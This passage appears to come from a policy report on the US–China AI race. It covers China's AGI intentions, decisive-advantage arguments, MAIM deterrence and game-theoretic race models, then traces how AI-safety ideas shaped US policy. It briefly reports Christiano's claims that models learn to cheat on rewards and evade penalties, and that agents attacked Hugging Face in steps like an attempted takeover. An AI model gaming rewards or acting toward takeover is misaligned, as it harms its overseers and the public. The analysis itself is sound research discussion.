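China's AI funding also looks small for a national race. In February 2025 Alibaba promised about $52 billion over three years for AI and cloud computing. The Bank of China announced about $28 billion a year for five years, though some of that is for robotics, new materials and other industries. Together that is about $45 billion a year, roughly a sixteenth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026. The total leaves out ByteDance, Tencent and others, so the real gap is smaller. Transformer reported that Zhipu, one of China's best-known AI start-ups, had raised only about $2 billion by 2026, including from its stock market listing.

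ChinaTalk's believer argues that China would build giant clusters if American export controls didn't limit its supply of chips. The sceptic answers that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them across many small data centres. A government racing to AGI would probably have concentrated them.

Chinese models are still close behind American ones. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War* cites estimates that put DeepSeek's V4 three to six months behind its American equivalent in April 2026. Emil Michael estimated a slightly longer American lead of six to 12 months. We can't infer what Beijing wants from either estimate, because a country that only meant to copy good models and sell them cheaply would also stay close behind. But if Chinese companies can stay that close on much less money, following must be far cheaper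 than leading, which makes it harder for any leader to pull far ahead.

### Who built the story of a Chinese race

Ó hÉigeartaigh has made the fullest case that US-associated actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the idea that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He found no support for a Chinese race in public statements or in what is known of China's investments.

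As early as 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument about a different technology, citing Chinese competition to oppose restrictions on facial recognition. In 2024 the US-China commission recommended an American AGI Manhattan Project. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence "threadbare".

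A claim can still be true when the people making it profit from it, and the word "almost" in Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion is hard to test. The sceptics are also a fairly small circle. The journalist who wrote the Transformer article co-wrote a study of the same subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him for much of what they write about China. ChinaTalk's verdict is useful partly because it comes from outside that group, as does the account of Brian Tse, who runs a Beijing consultancy on AI safety. Tse said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that Chinese developers care less than Americans about when AGI will arrive or whether AI can improve itself, and more about practical uses.

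### How much official silence proves

A government racing to AGI in secret would not announce it in a Five-Year Plan. When China's leaders promise to avoid unrestrained competition, they may not want to alarm Washington, as ChinaTalk's believer says.

Chinese officials could keep a goal of reaching AGI quiet, but a huge data centre is harder to hide because it needs land, power stations and hundreds of thousands of chips. Beijing also turned away most of the H200 chips that Trump had approved, which would be an odd choice if it expected computing power to decide the race within a few years. China could still be racing by a route that needs less computing, which some Chinese scientists think is possible. Official silence proves little by itself, but together with China's scattered chips and the refused imports, it is fairly good evidence that China is not racing to AGI.

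That evidence may go out of date. In April 2025 Xi called on the country to "secure a competitive edge in AI", according to *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (Wong, 2025). That phrase is still about leading in AI. But Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, subtitled "Without looking like it", opens with a warning from Dean Ball, the critic of the commission's Manhattan Project. In December 2025 Ball said he was glad that China's government did not seem to believe strongly in AGI. He thought that if it came to believe late, it would have to pay more to catch up and might do something dangerous.

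Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign in October 2026 that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The public evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI while the state mainly wants useful AI, and that the state could change its goal before outsiders noticed.

### How a lead could become decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the belief in a decisive advantage the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, the advantage would start with an intelligence explosion. Even a shortage of chips or electricity might not stop the leader for long, because its AI could help design better chips.

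Next, the leader applies its AI to weapons. It might build huge swarms of coordinated drones, or launch cyberattacks that stop a rival from retaliating. Automated factories might also produce thousands of interceptors for every missile the rival could fire. The leader could then force other countries to close their AI programmes, which would make its position permanent.

China's nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a decisive American win. The United States would not dominate China in Bostrom's sense while China could still destroy American cities, so it would have to find China's submarines and mobile launchers or stop nearly every missile. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if a superintelligence planned them.

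### Why rivals might keep up

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Being at level 30 might be decisive against a rival at level 15, but not against one at level 29. Suppose a decisive advantage takes a lead of 15 levels. If AI advances by one level a month, a country six months ahead leads by only six levels. If AI research speeds up to three levels a month, the same six months amount to 18 levels, which is enough. But if the rival then steals the leader's newest model and needs a month to get it running, the lead falls to three levels.

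Theft is a realistic worry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that most people rate AI companies' computer security at two or three on a five-step scale, where only level five stops a determined foreign state. Rivals can also copy legally. oiip's *The Great AI Game*, published in July 2026, reports that open models have consistently closed the gap with the leaders within months. An article from the Lowy Institute concludes that if American laboratories reached superintelligence, Chinese ones could probably follow closely, so the advantage would have to be decisive almost at once.

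New weapons also take time to build. An AI might design a superb drone in an afternoon, but an army would still need factories and materials to make it in large numbers. A rival that anticipated this could sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres before the weapons were ready.

Several of these objections would not hold in an intelligence explosion, because rivals would have little time to copy or sabotage the leader. But the leader would also be more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no country would hold the advantage. A decisive advantage seems possible, but it requires very rapid progress, good security, a rival that does not act to stop the leader, and an AI that stays under control. Officials who treat it as the automatic result of reaching AGI first are assuming all four conditions.

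### RAND's five problems and a proposal for deterrence

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND described five hard problems that AGI could create for national security:

- a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage;
- a broader shift in the balance of power, for example through faster economic growth;
- help for non-experts who want to make weapons of mass destruction;
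- AI systems that act as independent players in the world;
- instability while countries are still trying to build AGI.

Of the problems on the list, only the wonder weapon makes reaching AGI first decisive. Reaching it first does not by itself stop an amateur from making a virus, and a race makes the last problem worse. A government that organises its whole policy around winning could therefore neglect most of these problems.

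The following month, the prominent AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Wang was an unlikely co-author, because in January he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The three men warned that competing powers might accept a large risk of losing control rather than fall behind, and compared this to "global Russian roulette".

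"Superintelligence Strategy" proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If a country made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would wreck the project, first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. No government would make such a bid if they all expected this response.

MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls. In nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see. MAIM would require a government to act first against a data center, because its spies think they know what is running inside. The spies may be wrong, and the target country may have nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a commentary by RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr among the works that explain why such a system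 may be unstable. Rendall and colleagues, who cite a RAND working paper on preventive attack, find it hard to imagine Washington or Beijing going to war over an activity that still looks harmless.

Progress in security and algorithms could also make MAIM's threat harder to carry out. If AI companies learned to block hackers and saboteurs, governments could carry out the threat only with missiles. Better algorithms could eventually let countries train powerful AI without huge data centres, which would leave no obvious targets. MAIM might allow more time for safety research and diplomacy, but only if both governments already took superintelligence seriously enough to fear each other's reaction.

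### Two countries in a hurry

A small example with invented numbers shows when haste makes sense. Two countries are trying to build AGI, and each can be careful or hasty. The winner gets 90 and the loser gets 10. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, worth 50 on average. If only one is hasty, it wins. But each hasty country risks causing a disaster, such as losing control of its AI, which leaves both with −100.

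The table gives one country's average result in each situation. For example, if the risk is 5 percent, a country that hurries alone has a 95 percent chance of getting 90 and a 5 percent chance of getting −100, for an average of 80.5.

| Risk of disaster from each hasty country | Both careful | Hasty, rival careful | Careful, rival hasty | Both hasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 80.5 | 4.5 | 35.4 |
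| 25% | 50 | 42.5 | −17.5 | −15.6 |
| 30% | 50 | 33 | −23 | −26.5 |

At 5 percent, haste is better whatever the rival does, so both countries hurry and get 35.4 when they could have had 50. At 30 percent, care is always better. At 25 percent, care is better if the rival is careful, but haste is slightly less bad if the rival is hasty.

"The Manhattan Trap", a 2024 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, describes a situation like the one at 25 percent and calls it a trust dilemma, because both countries would choose care if each could be sure the other would too. The paper also argues that the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would be decisive, is a reason not to race. If it is decisive, a rival has good reason to attack before it is finished, the racers have good reason to neglect safety, and whoever controls the winning system could dominate the winning country's own citizens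 too.

In "Against racing to AGI", the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by changing the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the value of both countries racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is less certain than supporters of racing think. A country now gets 3 if its rival holds back, whether or not it races itself. If the rival races, the country still does better by racing, which gets it 1 instead of 0. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they don't think any rival is certain to.

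They add that speed weakens safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests that find a danger also help little if nobody is willing to stop development.

The size of the prize matters as much as the risk of disaster. If the winner gets 90, hurrying alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 21 percent. If the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, it stops being worthwhile at about 6 percent. Someone who doubts that the advantage would be decisive would therefore prefer caution at a much lower risk.

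Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race: the United States could lose it, it could lead to war, or people could lose control of superintelligence. In the example, losing corresponds to the 10, and the other two are shared disasters. They think fear alone could cause a war. A government might be quick to fire in a crisis if it believed, even wrongly, that its nuclear weapons were about to become useless. Tension over Taiwan, where many advanced chips are made, makes such a crisis easier to imagine.

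Leopold Aschenbrenner would answer that a country can race ahead first and use its lead to work on safety later. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes both that China won't attack in the meantime and that Washington will want to slow down when the time comes. They add that Trump's administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human aims. That criticism looks a little harsh after the June memorandum on controllable military AI and the September Accord, but neither commits the United States to slow down once it is ahead.

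Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause a disaster. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but such an AI would not necessarily cause a disaster. Two governments can disagree about the risk, and one that puts it at 5 percent will hurry even if its rival thinks it is much higher.

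### Could American talk start the race?

At a risk of 25 percent, each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Washington can therefore change Beijing's best choice from being careful to hurrying just by announcing that it is racing. In September 2026 Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a Chinese official who took that literally would have reason to recommend a crash programme.

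There is little direct evidence that American rhetoric has had this effect. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening talk of a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but American rhetoric could plausibly weaken Chinese officials and scientists who favour caution in this way.

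Actions probably drive the rivalry more than speeches do. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and China's responses as a "snowball effect", in which each measure provokes a stronger one. That struggle would go on even if nobody had ever mentioned AGI, and China set its goal of leading the world in AI years before American officials began to talk about a race to AGI.

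The writer Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, accepts that the United States might well win a race it had started, because "it is easy to win a race when only one side is racing". But if China reached AGI a year or two later, he argues, the United States would have to use that time to stop China, or else share the world with a rival it had taught to race.

ChinaTalk named two signs that would show a change in Beijing's approach: a rapid concentration of resources and a new tone in public statements. Two years after the US-China commission called for an American Manhattan Project, neither sign has clearly appeared. This is some evidence against the fear that American rhetoric alone would provoke China into a race. But Washington never built the project, so we don't know how Beijing would respond to a real one.

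## How far did US policy echo arguments from the AI safety community?

People worried about AI safety warned against a race to AGI more than ten years before a congressional commission recommended one. American officials later adopted some of their language and reasoning. Critics, and some of the people who were worried, have therefore blamed the AI safety community for the race.

### What safety writers said about races

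In an essay on arms races, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) started from the idea of an intelligence explosion. They then worked with Nick Bostrom on a mathematical model of the race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). They assumed that the first AI would be very powerful and asked how careful each team would be if cutting corners helped it finish first. They found that more teams or more hostility between them can make a disaster more likely.

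An example with two teams shows why hostility matters. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility.

Suppose the leader is ahead in skill by *Δ* and picks safety level *s*. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which makes winning worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the follower's hostility to the leader. The follower is content to lose as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut. With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.4, that level is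 0.5. If the follower thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, *e* is 1 and the level falls to 0.2.

The same formula is also an argument for a large lead, since doubling *Δ* doubles the safety the leader can maintain while staying ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner wants America well ahead for this reason. People who accept the model can still disagree about whether to widen the lead or reduce the hostility.

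*Racing to the precipice* also finds, more surprisingly, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. A team that discovers its rival is close behind has a new reason to cut corners. Biden's memorandum and Trump's AI Action Plan both called for more intelligence on foreign AI. That intelligence could increase the danger if it showed a close race. But if it showed that China wasn't racing, there would be one fewer team, and the danger would fall.

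In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI as a race could do harm even if nobody was seriously running one, because it would encourage people to neglect safety and make cooperation harder. They thought winning such a race could also be dangerous, since it might give one group enormous power.

By November 2026 the warnings were much more urgent. Paul Christiano, who had discussed Bostrom's book in the 2014 reading group, gave three lectures in Toronto that month. He had led safety work at the government's AI testing institute from 2024 to 2026 and now sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano said there was a high risk of AI taking over within three years. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought the chance was roughly 50 percent. He admitted that any such number is an opinion, because nobody has a model or past cases to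 calculate it from.

Christiano argues that companies reward AI models for high scores during training, so the models learn to pursue high scores, and some of them cheat. When a company penalises cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July went through nearly the same steps as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely.

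Paul Christiano told Patel (2026) that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. China comes up in the interview mainly as a reason to pause early. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, a company might notice during an intelligence explosion that its AI was becoming dangerous, but be unable to slow down because China could steal the same system and continue.

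In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees about theft but thinks people worry far too much about rivals simply catching up during a pause. He also expects many people to doubt the claim that an incident like the Hugging Face attack could grow until nobody could recover from it.

Other safety writers had also turned to the idea of slowing AI development. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote "AI 2027", discussed how Washington and Beijing could agree to slow down in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. In November he debated Ege Erdil, who sees about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should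 do next* (2026) reports that they still agreed America should stop antagonising China if it is going to need a treaty. The essay *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* is more doubtful, arguing that a wiser civilisation would hold AI back but that the hard question is whether countries can do so in practice.

### Five official texts compared

The table shows which of the six claims that make up the idea of a race to AGI appear in each of five official texts. "Implied" means that a text contains an instruction that would make little sense without the claim, but does not state the claim itself.

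| Text | AGI is near | The first to reach it gains a decisive advantage | China is racing for it | Compute decides the outcome | Loss of control is a serious danger | What the government should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Memorandum | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied | Implied | Stated: use AI faster, test models, set global norms |
| USCC recommendation | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Absent | Stated: race to AGI |
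| AI Action Plan | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied | Implied | Stated: build faster, sell American AI abroad |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 1535 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied | Stated: study AGI |
| Super Intelligence Force announcement | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated: keep America in the lead |
| Safety writers, 2013 to 2026 | Stated by 2026 | Stated, if people can control it | Disputed | Implied | Stated | Stated by most: slow down and cooperate |

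None of the official texts states any of the first five claims outright. The US-China commission's recommendation comes closest, but it gives no date for AGI and does not say that losing would be permanent. It still implies that a loss would be permanent, because a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project is hard to justify if the runner-up can soon catch up. Michael Kuiken added this claim when he defended the recommendation at a hearing.

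The AI Action Plan is harder to classify. Trump's talk of dominance could be read as a claim that AGI would give a decisive advantage, but the plan ties dominance to having the largest AI ecosystem, not to AGI. It is less clear whether the plan echoes the argument about loss of control. Its research on control is meant for military use, and a system that ignores its limits would worry a commander as well as a safety researcher, even if it were far from capable of taking over a country.

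Congress asked in the defence law whether adversaries were pursuing AGI, but did not claim that they were. It also told the Pentagon's committee to plan how to limit the risks of such systems, which implies some concern about control.

No text denies any of the claims either, but officials did so elsewhere. For example, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI was close, and Trump called AI's risks a hoax. Officials may therefore have left AGI out of a document because they didn't believe the claims about it, or only because they were cautious about putting a belief in writing.

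### Words, premises and conclusions

"Super Intelligence" is the most obvious term that officials and safety writers share, but similar wording does not prove influence, and this example is especially weak evidence because the meanings differ. Trump wanted a more attractive name for AI, while Bostrom used "superintelligence" to warn about machines that outthink us.

People can argue for opposite policies from the same premise. Sacks said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also puts the lead at about six months, but argues that America has room to slow down. America has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and Chinese companies keep up partly by using American chips and copying American models. If Washington cut off access to both, it could use the extra time to make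 AI safe.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. If American companies held back their new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from them, and the gap might stay about the same. Limits on American companies' computing power, or on using AI to do AI research, would shrink the lead more, though ChinaTalk expects they probably wouldn't eliminate it. Holding back models only helps if Chinese companies can't steal the unreleased ones, which is Christiano's worry.

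Officials and safety writers have also both supported controls on chip exports, protection for model weights and government tests of dangerous abilities. According to the summaries in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the organization's list of steps the new Congress could take right away included securing weights and restoring chip controls on China, both of which a China hawk could support.

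The measures officials adopted barely slow American companies. Chip controls slow China, better security protects the American lead, and the tests were voluntary. Most safety writers now think the United States should slow its own developers, but no administration has accepted that. Christiano spent about two years inside the government, under both Biden and Trump, so officials had many chances to hear the argument.

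### Did officials keep the promise of AGI and drop the danger?

The US-China commission echoed arguments from the AI safety community. Its recommendation contains more of the race premises than any other text in the table. But it includes no safety tests, and Kuiken avoided answering a question about control.

Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine, the belief that AI can give a decisive advantage, with an "extinction doctrine", in which people lose control of superintelligence and die out or never regain power. Both doctrines predict very fast progress and extremely powerful AI. They differ mainly over whether the people who build it can control it. Someone who accepts nearly everything a safety writer believes can therefore end up wanting to race just by assuming that engineers will solve the control problem.

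Biden's memorandum and Trump's plan show almost the reverse of the commission's pattern, with some precautions against uncontrolled AI and nothing on AGI. They are closer to what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine", in which AI does much of people's work without overturning the economy or the balance of power. The precautions are also useful for systems far short of AGI, which may be why officials in two very different administrations could accept them.

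Vice President Vance also acknowledged the danger. He doubted that America could pause if China did not, which is a judgment about which danger is worse, and a safety writer who disagreed would have to address that comparison.

By September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the problem of controlling AI had become harder to ignore. The White House Accord covered control over the AI itself, though Trump's order the same day still left out AGI.

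### What else could explain the race talk?

American officials had reasons to compete with China long before they talked about AGI. The US-China commission dates from 2000 and China's AI plan from 2017. The broad chip controls of October 2022 came almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This older rivalry is enough to explain most talk of leadership, including the Super Intelligence Force's instructions.

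It doesn't explain why the commission chose AGI for its top recommendation in 2024. The commission could have asked for a big quantum programme instead, as it did a year later, so someone had to bring AGI into the China report.

AI companies are the most obvious possible source of the race framing. As early as 2017, Sam Altman was citing a Chinese AGI project to ask for government money. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that companies which warn of catastrophe make themselves look indispensable, and that each can present its own speed as safe, and caution as reckless, by pointing to someone less careful. He also blames effective altruists, whose money and jobs in government helped to spread the idea. Lindsay calls this sort of exaggeration "securitization". He compares it to exaggerating the threat of catastrophic cyberwar, which draws attention away from the far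 more common problem of ordinary spying.

The companies did not all want the same policies, though. Nvidia fought limits on chip exports, while Anthropic asked for tighter ones. Warnings of catastrophe also led to bills that companies are unlikely to have wanted, such as the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill and Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. The administration gave companies faster permits while Sacks was saying AGI wasn't close. Companies could cite the race when asking for favours, but most of what they got didn't depend on anyone expecting AGI.

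A broader explanation is hype. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes AGI as "deep hype", a promise so distant and loosely defined that nobody can check it now, which lets it keep attracting money and attention. The commission's proposal fits this description closely, since the commission asked Congress to fund AGI without saying how anyone would know when it had arrived.

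Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, compares the promises of superintelligence to those he has long heard about nuclear fusion. He says fusion researchers at least know what they are trying to build, while nobody knows how to measure superintelligence. He also thinks that presenting superintelligence as a matter of national security "helps blow past the usual objections" to spending on it.

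Part of Donovan's case soon looked outdated. In December 2025 he called the models "bad at math", but eleven months later Christiano argued that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). This makes hype a less convincing explanation for official alarm in 2026 than for the 2024 recommendation, though it doesn't show that AGI has arrived or that Donovan was wrong about measuring it.

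Politicians could also see for themselves that AI was improving. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* treats ChatGPT's release as the moment AI stopped being a fringe subject. Senators were questioning Altman about AI within six months. In 2026, Trump's order on testing models followed the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos, and the Accord followed that summer's break-ins.

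Jacob Coxon's resignation is probably the best test of whether arguments or events moved people. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* points out that Geoffrey Hinton left Google with similar fears in 2023 and Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. Neither got nearly as much attention as Coxon did in September 2026. The essay tentatively suggests that this was because AI had just solved a famous mathematical problem and the Hugging Face attack had frightened people. The warning had hardly changed, so events probably made most of the difference.

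But AI progress alone does not explain why a government would choose to race. Britain could see the same models in 2023 and, as O'Sullivan notes, set up a taskforce on their extreme risks. American officials were more likely to think of China because they had already spent years competing with it. The safety community mainly contributed the idea that a single kind of machine could matter more than everything else in that competition. The evidence that can be dated suggests that the commission's recommendation required both the older rivalry and that idea, though the documents do not show who brought the idea to Kuiken.

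### Who is responsible?

When the commission published its recommendation in November 2024, some effective altruists blamed themselves. In an online discussion, one described crying all day and said the community had been careless, because many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay. Another thought Aschenbrenner would not have written it without the movement's ideas and the people who mentored him. A less sympathetic commenter called the result predictable, because the movement had spent years telling people that AGI was close and immensely powerful, and some of them were bound to ignore the warning and try to build it first.

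Others rejected the blame, arguing that nobody had made Aschenbrenner write his chapter on beating China and that his mentors had presumably not hoped for an arms race. Many people in the movement had avoided talking publicly about AI's power to avoid encouraging one. One of them doubted that keeping quiet had helped, since the power would become obvious anyway. Another commenter compared the movement to the physicists of the 1930s. The atomic bomb depended on their work, but it isn't clear that they could have prevented it by behaving better.

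The complaint persists in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, where a speaker says that "AI 2027" and "Situational Awareness" helped create the race by describing it.

Washington might have come to describe AI as a race to AGI even without Aschenbrenner's essay, because Eric Schmidt's staff were writing about AGI before it appeared. It is much harder to guess what would have happened without the whole AI safety community. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out in 2014, and the next year he helped to found OpenAI, whose models later made politicians pay attention to AGI.

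The chip controls are more serious grounds for criticizing the AI safety community than the essays are, because former staff of CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded, worked on the controls in government. One forum writer called them a declaration of hostility that pushes the US and Chinese economies apart and so makes an arms race more likely. But some version of the controls would probably have come anyway, since Schmidt's commission had recommended them on ordinary security grounds and hostility to China was one of the few things both parties agreed on. The controls are also much of the reason America leads in computing power, and safety writers now want to use that lead to slow AI development.

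Beijing's reaction could still show which side was right. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy on Biden's National Security Council, told 80,000 Hours that China's government had been "much less oriented" toward AGI than its companies, but that "even that is changing". He thinks Washington would send a "costly signal" that it takes the risks seriously if it regulated its own AI companies. Chip controls on China cannot send that signal, because China and American chip sellers bear most of the cost.

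People who defend the community's work in Washington can point to safeguards that might not exist without it, such as the government's testing institute, which survived the change of president. These are clear gains if the United States would have raced anyway, but they are small. The institute runs on about $15 million a year, 80,000 Hours reports, and Britain spends roughly 50 times as much on its own institute, relative to the size of its economy.
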